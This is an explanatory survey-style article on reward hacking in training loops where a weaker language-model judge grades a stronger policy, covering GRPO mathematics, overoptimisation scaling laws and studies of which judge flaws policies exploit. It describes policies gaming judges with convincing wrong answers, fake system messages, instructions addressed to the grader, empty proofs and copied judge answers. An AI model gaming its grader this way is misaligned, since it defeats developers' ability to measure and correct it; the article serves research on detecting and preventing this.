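# Reward hacking when a weaker language model grades a stronger one

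## What is a self-improving loop with a model as judge, and when is it being gamed?

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system raises its training score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. When large language models are trained, the score often comes from a second language model that grades each answer. Using these grades for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It extends training to tasks that, unlike arithmetic, a program cannot check, such as summarizing a long document or doing open-ended research. But the grader sometimes makes mistakes, and training then rewards answers that did not deserve their high grades. This problem is commonly expected to be worse when the grader is less capable than the model it grades.

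The policy is the model being improved, and the judge is the model that grades it. The judge stands in for a trusted measure called the gold label, such as a known correct answer. Experimenters use the gold label to check the loop but do not use it in training.

### One turn of the loop

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this loop at a small scale. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the tasks were grade-school arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. The judge received a problem and one proposed answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. It was a reference-free judge, meaning that it did not receive the reference answer. The reward was how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No",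 rescaled to between 0 and 1. The training algorithm then made the better-scored answers more likely, and the updated policy wrote the next 64 answers. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and the judge stayed frozen, meaning that it was not updated during the run.

The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which grades on a curve. It takes the reward for an answer, subtracts the average reward of all the answers to the same problem, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and it sets how hard the update pushes towards that answer or away from it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, work this out for groups of eight and a judge that simply accepts or rejects. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted answer has the advantage

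$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of them gets about 0.54. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. An answer's correctness affects its advantage only through the judge's verdict.

Many such updates move the policy away from its starting point, and KL divergence measures how far. For a policy $\pi$ that started as $\pi_0$, it is the average of $\ln\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\right)$ over answers $y$ that $\pi$ generates for a task $x$, measured in nats. At 5 nats, an answer from $\pi$ is typically about 150 times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_0$. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to $\pi_0$. Wang's runs and those of Lyu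 and colleagues had no such penalty.

### The forms the loop takes

Reinforcement learning is one of four common ways to act on a judge's scores.

- In reinforcement learning the scores update the policy's parameters after every batch of answers.
- In repeated preference training the judge sorts a batch into better and worse answers, the developer trains the policy to prefer the better ones (often by direct preference optimisation, DPO), and the new policy writes the next batch.
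- In best-of-n selection the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, with no training at all.
- In revision in context a model rewrites an answer, or the prompt that steers later answers, in response to the judge's scores or comments.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changes to weights, selection and text within one formal framework. Best-of-n can only return answers that the starting model could have written, and its KL divergence from that model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples. It doesn't affect later answers unless someone trains on the selected ones. A revised prompt affects every later answer. Anyone can read the prompt, but that may not help much in predicting its effect, because a one-line edit can change a model's behaviour a great deal while a long addition can change almost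 nothing. Training can make answers common that the starting model would almost never have produced.

Real pipelines mix these forms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys how scoring models are used to choose or refine answers when the model is in use, to filter a model's own answers into training data for its next version, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In self-rewarding systems, the same model is both policy and judge.

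### Why the judge is often the weaker model

One reason is the amount of computation that grading takes. A 150-step run like Wang's needs 9,600 verdicts, and the 300-step runs of Lyu and colleagues needed 76,800 each, with policies that are tiny by commercial standards. Grading against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, multiplies the work because the judge must check each criterion separately. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used science questions with seven or eight criteria on average. In their training runs, a judge with 8 billion parameters took 10.7 times as long to grade as one with 1.7 billion.

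Developers also end up with weaker judges because of the order in which they build models. A developer training the most capable model yet has nothing better to grade it with, so the natural grader is a model from the previous generation. Alibaba's Qwen team did this in part of its pipeline, where the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the new model's answers (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). That judge was given a reference answer, which makes grading much easier because the judge need only compare two answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that, on two popular benchmarks, checking an answer without a reference can be almost as hard for a model as producing one.

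A judge can also become the weaker model during training. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose a frozen judge that was slightly better than the policy at solving the problems at first, but the policy soon overtook it.

### What "weaker" can mean

Studies use "weaker" in at least three senses. The judge may have fewer parameters than the policy, solve fewer of the tasks itself, or be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is its job in the loop.

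Two rates describe that last ability. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Neither means much alone, because a judge that accepts everything has a perfect true-positive rate. When the judge returns a graded score, the developer also chooses the threshold for acceptance, and a stricter threshold lowers both rates. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUC measures only ranking, while *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a study of cheap and expensive verifiers, reports calibration separately, as the average squared distance between the judge's score and the truth.

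Two of Wang's judges show how the meanings come apart. Both graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which itself solved 0.61 of the 200 test problems.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Share of test problems solved | 0.585 | 0.605 |
| AUC on the policy's answers | 0.702 | 0.677 |
| False-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 0.80 | 0.547 | 0.555 |

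The Qwen3 judge is well under half the size of the other and solves slightly fewer problems, but it separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better. The differences are small (four problems out of 200 in solving), and Wang computed no interval for the difference in AUC, so the pair is only an illustration and doesn't establish a difference between the two models. Xie and colleagues found a much larger advantage for a smaller judge. They trained a linear classifier to predict verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On their science questions, it scored 0.835 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with reference labels that weighs acceptances and rejections equally. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.609, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 when it wrote out its own. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier,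 because it was trained on labels from GPT-4o, which also supplied the reference labels. Still, one can't tell much about a judge from its parameter count without also knowing how its verdicts are produced.

Solving ability is a better but imperfect guide to how well a model judges. Liu and colleagues found a close relationship between reasoning and judging ability, especially in mathematics and coding. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise found a strong correlation between accuracy at solving and accuracy at checking, but how much easier checking was than solving depended on the task. A sudoku grid takes far less work to check than to fill in, while checking a matrix product offers no such shortcut. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked their own solutions to open-ended frontier mathematics problems line by line, and they judged steps correctly more often than they had written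 correct steps. On some tasks, a judge may therefore need less ability than the policy has. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one, and attributes this to how reliably a judge applies the rubric.

A judge's discrimination also depends on which policy's answers it is grading. The Qwen2.5-1.5B judge had an AUC of 0.740 on the answers of Wang's smaller policy and 0.677 on those of the larger one, and the other three judges that graded both policies also had lower AUCs on the larger policy's answers. This complicates measuring the capability gap between policy and judge. Some studies use the ratio of parameter counts, while Wang's main measure is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The Qwen3 judge is only 0.39 times the size of its policy, but it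 is ahead by about 0.4 on Wang's measure. That positive value means little, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and an accuracy near zero on problems like these, so the two scales have different starting points.

### When a rising score counts as hacking

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Goodhart's law now refers to any measure that loses its value by becoming a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among several sources of reward hacking, and uses the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and therefore closes its eyes. The paper also describes an imbalance that matters for weak judges, which is that the learner may be powerful while the reward function is static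 and cannot respond to attempts to game it. One possible remedy it suggests is to make the reward function itself an agent, provided it is "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the system it checks.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy, the measure used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

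$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it leaves half as many rooms clean. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible randomised policy is allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every real judge is hackable by that standard. This means that optimisation could go wrong, but not that it has done so in a particular run.

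*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy ends with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This definition is clear, but too strict for many loops with a judge, where the score rises while accuracy stays the same. This report therefore uses a wider definition of judge hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors, without a matching gain on the gold label.

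Hacking begins when training makes the judge's mistaken verdicts more common, so a single mistake does not qualify. In one of Wang's runs, the policy correctly solved a picture-counting problem up to the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and wrote 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave it 0.82 out of 1. Any judge makes some errors like this on any batch.

Measuring how far a loop has gamed its judge requires subtracting the errors present at the start. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes repeated preference training of a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, in which the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. The final judge-truth gap, acceptance minus accuracy, was 0.735, but it was already 0.507 before any training, so the loop added only about 0.23. Lyu and colleagues therefore count only the rise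 above step 0. Wang uses a "fooled fraction", which is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has a fooled fraction of one half, because the rate rose 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

If a judge's errors are random, so that it accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, they slow training but don't steer the model toward any particular kind of wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues average eight verdicts per answer, which reduces this noise but doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Wahi points out that adding the same bonus to every score is also harmless, because the judge still ranks the answers correctly.

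A real gain shows up as higher accuracy on the gold label. When training with a judge produces no such gain, the cleanest way to check whether the judge is the cause is to run the same recipe with the gold label as the reward. Wang did this for 150 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 0.054 in accuracy on unseen problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). No judge had produced a detectable improvement, so the missing gain for that policy is due to the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. Since the gold label did not detectably help this policy either, its flat accuracy under a judge cannot be attributed to the judge.

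Accuracy on the training answers can also overstate what a model has learned. Language models usually write by sampling, which picks each word partly by chance, but they can also write greedily, always taking the most probable next word. Under a 3-billion-parameter judge, the sampled accuracy of Wang's larger policy rose by 0.23 in the first 50 steps, while its greedy accuracy moved by 0.035, within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more likely to give the answers it already rated most probable. This sharpening produces more correct answers when the model is sampled, but it is neither a new ability nor an exploit of the judge. The runs with gold rewards showed the same sharpening at step 50.

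## Why does optimising against a judge reward the judge's mistakes?

The share of answers that a judge accepts combines correct answers and convincing wrong ones, and a policy that trains on the judge's verdicts cannot tell the two apart. Let $p$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate, $f$ its false-positive rate and $q$ the share of all answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

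$$q = p\,t + (1-p)\,f.$$

Suppose the policy writes 100 answers and gets 40 right, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 38 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so $q$ is 0.56. Now suppose that after some training the policy still gets 40 right, but the judge accepts 80% of its wrong answers. The judge still accepts 38 correct answers but now accepts 48 wrong ones, so $q$ rises to 0.86 with no gain in accuracy, and most of the answers that training reinforces are wrong.

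The equation also shows that, at the start, a policy gains almost as much from getting wrong answers past the judge as from being right. One more percentage point of accuracy raises acceptance by $t - f$, or 0.65 points, while one more point on the false-positive rate raises it by $1 - p$, or 0.60 points. Once the false-positive rate has reached 0.80, another point of accuracy adds only 0.15 points, so successful hacking also removes most of the incentive to solve the problem. The most accurate policy doesn't get the highest score either. A policy that solved every problem would score 0.95, because this judge rejects 5% of correct answers, while one that stayed at 40% accuracy but got all its wrong answers past the judge would score 0.98.

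Epidemiologists have long used the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies their correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language-model judges. Solving the equation for accuracy gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

The correction matters even without training. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a true-positive rate of 0.9. The judge's raw acceptance rate overstates accuracy when the true value is below 0.75 and understates it when the true value is above 0.75. But the correction needs error rates that still hold for the answers being graded. In the training example above, someone who measured $f = 0.30$ before training and then saw an acceptance rate of 0.86 would calculate an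 accuracy of 0.86, more than twice the true value.

Subtracting accuracy from acceptance gives the judge-truth gap:

$$q - p = (1-p)\,f - p\,(1-t) \le 1 - p.$$

The gap cannot exceed $1 - p$ because the judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. In the example, the gap grows from 0.16 to 0.46, and the limit is 0.60. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the final gap was 0.735, close to its limit of 0.791, when the policy answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, the gap was 0.086 and the limit was 0.164. On hard tasks, accuracy is low, so almost the whole score could come from wrong answers. The limit also rises if training makes the policy less accurate. A fall in accuracy from 0.40 to 0.05 raises it from 0.60 to 0.95.

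### How a frozen judge's error rate can rise

A false-positive rate of 0.30 need not ruin a training run if it stays at 0.30. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a grader whose error rates never change. In the simplest version of their model, accuracy on a problem changes over training time $s$ as

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = \eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $t - f$ is positive, so that difference alone decides the direction. If the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, accuracy rises, and errors only slow it down. If it accepts wrong answers more often, accuracy falls. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, corrupted its rewards at random, and found the switch from learning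 to unlearning where the model predicts it.

Other experiments with random errors also found mild damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak unit-test score of 0.869 when the verifier accepted 30% of incorrect programs and rejected 30% of correct ones, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, with one random seed. The delay can still matter in a run of fixed length, because the model's prediction of eventual full accuracy assumes unlimited training.

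A language-model judge's errors are not random in this sense, since it accepts some kinds of wrong answer much more readily than others. Its false-positive rate is an average over whatever wrong answers the policy happens to write:

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of wrong answers that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the judge accepts that kind. Freezing the judge fixes every $f_k$, but training changes the shares. Suppose that the judge accepts 20% of plain mistakes and 90% of some more convincing kind. If one wrong answer in seven is of the convincing kind, the overall rate is 0.30. If training raises that to six in seven, the rate is 0.80, although the judge has not changed at all.

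*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random grading errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the answer contains. The experimenters trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers. An exact program graded the answers, with errors added deliberately. Accepting wrong answers at random mostly delayed learning. When the program instead accepted any answer close enough to the true one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy levelled off too low.

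In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, and the outcome depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model reached a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct grader. When the word was a polite opener, the model learned to put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic and stalled at 64.3%. When it was the name of a programming language, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write imitation code and then state an arbitrary number as its output. The rate at which the grader wrongly accepted answers at the start was a poor predictor of collapse, which could happen even when that rate was very low. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when the grader accepted misses on one side of the true answer, but only plateaued when it accepted them on both sides, even though the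 second error pattern wrongly accepted strictly more answers. A plausible reason is that errors on both sides leave the true answer as a safe target, while errors on one side reward aiming away from it.

These errors were artificial and the grader was a program, so the accuracies don't carry over to language-model judges. But Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

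### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The classic measurements of this problem used reward models, which are language models fine-tuned on human preferences to give each answer a numerical score. Developers used these graders before it became common to prompt language models to act as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy optimises harder against a reward model.

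Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the gold label. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

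Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. Let $R(d)$ be the average gold score at that distance, on a scale where the starting policy scores zero. For best-of-n selection the results fitted

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning they fitted

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

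The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further optimisation eats into that gain. (The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, and Gao and colleagues did not expect it to hold there.)

Both curves rise and then fall, peaking at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If the formulas continue to hold, best-of-n has lost its entire gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its own. In terms of KL divergence, those points are at four and about 7.4 times the value at the peak. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only that score would see no sign of the peak.

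Quality rises early in optimisation because the proxy is right more often than not about answers like those it saw in training. Even then, some of the apparent gain is false. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for both quality and favourable noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. But under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, the real half keeps growing with the proxy score, so such noise cannot explain why quality eventually falls.

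They attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the answers the proxy learned from, though this is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiments did not isolate the cause. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy would learn to score length highly, and the policy would write longer and longer answers, even after extra length stopped improving them. This is the same process as the shift towards convincing wrong answers described above, but with a graded score instead of a yes or no.

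Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality fell less when policies were optimised against them. Gao and colleagues found little difference between policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they thought the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, so they advised caution in extrapolating. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

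*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the exact form is uncertain.

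Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles $\log M$ and raises the limit by only about 40%. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ fitted well, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, but for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted equally well. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed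 pool and did not train a policy. A judge that a developer merely prompts has no $M$ either, so the formula gives no safe amount of optimisation for one.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

An overoptimisation curve shows how much quality a policy loses but not which of the judge's flaws it will exploit. Researchers can look for flaws beforehand by showing the judge bad answers and recording which ones it accepts. But the policy won't learn to exploit even a large flaw if it never writes an answer that triggers it, because training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes.

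Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity called exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. In their experiments, the judge graded 256 answers at each training step, so multiplying a pattern's exposure by 256 gives the expected number of rewards for that pattern per step.

Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges of between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters on 471 mathematics problems. For each problem, they gave every judge an example of each of 14 types of answer that made no real attempt at a solution, including stray symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness, fake system messages and instructions addressed to the grader. The judges compared each answer with the correct one, which made their job easier than a reference-free judge's, but six of them often accepted at least some of these answers.

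The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote such answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct solutions, replaced about a quarter with the worthless answers, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each type of worthless answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every type appeared at every level. They recorded each type's exposure before reinforcement learning began.

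The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, including three controls without planted answers. A type counted as exploited when wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted rose, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two tests in a row. At least one type was exploited in 12 runs. Exposure identified the first type to be exploited in all 12, while the judge's false-positive rate alone did so in 6. The table also gives an AUC for each predictor, which here is the probability that the predictor ranks an exploited type above an unexploited one. The AUCs come from the 24 runs with the study's four core judges.

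| Predictor measured before training | First exploited type identified, out of 12 runs | AUC for exploited against unexploited types |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's answers alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank types | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate is already a good guide to which types are dangerous, and exposure mainly helps predict which comes first. The judge's ordinary accuracy is misleading here. One judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on correct and on wrong answers) of 0.979 on the policy's usual answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was fine-tuned from scored lower, at 0.933, but the policy exploited it in only one run of three.

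The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they began from only three fine-tuned policies. Lyu and colleagues ran a stricter test with six new starting policies. They planted two types in each, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different results. In one of these runs, the policy made an unfounded appeal to authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of those appeals. The policy asserted a proof without giving one in only 0.6% of its answers, but the judge accepted 90% of those. The expected number of rewards per step was therefore 3.3 for the appeals to authority and about 1.4 for the empty proofs. The policy exploited the appeals first, at step 60, even though the judge accepted a larger share of the empty proofs. Exposure correctly predicted which type the policy would exploit first in all six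 runs.

The timing supports the same explanation. The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and in the main runs each exploited type had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then. The model seems to start exploiting a type after a few hundred rewards, and to settle on the type that earns them fastest. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that the loss of accuracy from their artificial errors tracked the trigger word's initial frequency multiplied by how much better the answers containing it scored.

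Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one type of worthless answer makes up most of the policy's output, the judge accepts the average answer about as often as it accepts that type. Another type can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still writes it sometimes. In six runs a second type spread later, and in all six it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. A policy can therefore start with a flaw that is easy to find and later move to one that earns more reward.

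This also limits how much blocking a single flaw can help. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one type of flaw outright. In the two runs where they blocked the type that the policy had exploited first, it exploited another type only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

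### Why hard problems are more exposed

All the exploitation in these experiments occurred on hard problems. The original model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted answers, 12 ended in exploitation, compared with none of the 12 runs on easy problems.

The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems. Early in training, they accepted 14.7% of the planted types of answer on both sets. But the GRPO advantage of an accepted answer differed, because it shrinks as the judge accepts a larger share $q$ of the group. On a hard problem, the exploit may be the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of about 2.47, compared with 0.54 when the judge accepts six. Rejected answers are also penalised more on easy problems. Their advantage is $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$,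 which is about −0.35 when the judge accepts one answer in eight and −1.62 when it accepts six.

In the actual runs, judges that accepted worthless answers passed 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems in the first ten steps, and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. A type of answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer, so a type that passes half the time spreads where the judge accepts 20% of all answers and declines where it accepts 65%. Lyu and colleagues included this comparison in a refined version of exposure, which separated exploited from unexploited types slightly better, with an AUC of 0.993.

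The two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. An explanation based on difficulty does fit the earlier bound, because on hard problems the policy has more wrong answers that could pass as correct, and each one that passes has a larger effect on the policy.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main caveat is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 types. Even a judge that accepted all such answers would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times less than the lowest exposure at which any type took hold in the main runs. The three control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation. If the relation between exposure and timing held at that exposure, exploitation would begin after about 10,000 steps, but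 no run was long enough to test this. The experiment therefore shows which of the judge's flaws a policy comes to exploit when its answers already trigger several, but it provides little evidence about how often a policy would discover one unaided in a longer run.

Policies have found flaws in judges that nobody planted there. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to a stock phrase that introduces reasoning, with no reasoning after it. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

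Lyu and colleagues also left out the most ordinary way to fool a judge, a normal-looking solution with a mistake in it. Their detectors ignored any answer that contained real mathematical work. A policy writes such flawed solutions without having them planted, since any failed attempt could be one. The wrong answers that gained acceptance in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* were of this kind, cleanly laid out but with faulty arithmetic. By the exposure argument, such errors should spread early, because the policy already makes them often and the judge needs to miss only some of them. Lyu and colleagues did not test that prediction in any of their runs.

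## Why would a weaker judge make this worse?

Three things could go wrong when the judge is weaker than the policy. The judge may overlook more errors, so more wrong answers earn reward. It may reject correct answers that it cannot follow, so training penalises real improvement. And if it stays frozen while the policy changes, the policy may move away from the kinds of answers the judge could grade reliably. There is good evidence that weaker judges overlook more errors. The other two problems also occur, but they depend at least as much on the judge's strictness and on its being frozen as on its weakness.

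### Missed errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models catch each other's mistakes. Fifteen models, from one with 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without seeing a reference answer. Where possible, the sample for each problem contained four correct and four wrong answers, so a judge could not do well just by accepting most of them.

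As in the earlier studies of solving and judging, models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but the relationship was roughly linear only on problems of medium difficulty. In some cases, including when strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither helped much.

When a stronger model wrote the answers, judges also caught far fewer of its errors, while accepting only slightly more of its correct answers. The false-positive rate can therefore rise either because the judge is weaker or because the policy is stronger. These were natural errors, though, and no training had made them more convincing.

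A stronger policy also makes fewer errors, which partly offsets this. In the earlier example, the policy got 40 answers in 100 right and the judge wrongly accepted 30% of the other 60, or 18 answers. Suppose a stronger policy gets 80 right, but its errors are subtler and the judge accepts 60% of them. Only 12 wrong answers then earn reward. But each additional percentage point of accuracy raises the acceptance rate by 0.35 points instead of 0.65, so the policy gains less reward from solving more problems.

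### Rejected correct answers

An extreme example shows how rejecting correct answers could make a good policy worse. Suppose a judge solves 66 problems out of 100 and accepts only answers that match its own. The policy solves 90, including all 66 that the judge solves, and never makes the same mistake as the judge. The policy earns 66 rewards if it gives its own answers and 100 if it copies the judge's answer to every problem. Copying therefore maximizes the reward but lowers the policy's accuracy from 90% to 66%.

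Testing this judge before training would not reveal the danger. In that test, the judge accepts 66 of the policy's 90 correct answers (a true-positive rate of 0.73) and none of the policy's 10 wrong answers (a false-positive rate of zero). After training, the policy gives 34 wrong answers and the judge accepts all of them.

The 66% figure comes from a real judge, which got 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the validation problems right when Kenton and colleagues had it solve them itself. But the policy they trained against this judge reached 72.6% on the validation problems before its accuracy declined. That would be hard to explain if the judge had accepted only answers that matched its own, so the example is a limiting case.

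Copying is also hard to learn, because on a new problem the policy must predict the judge's wrong answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found little sign of such prediction in 814 reinforcement-learning runs. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 on new ones. The policies had mostly memorised which wrong answer to give to which question.

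They did generalise when a judge rejected correct answers to a whole kind of question. Yue and Vance trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering scored higher on average only if the judge accepted the answer more than half the time. At its default threshold, one 9-billion-parameter judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

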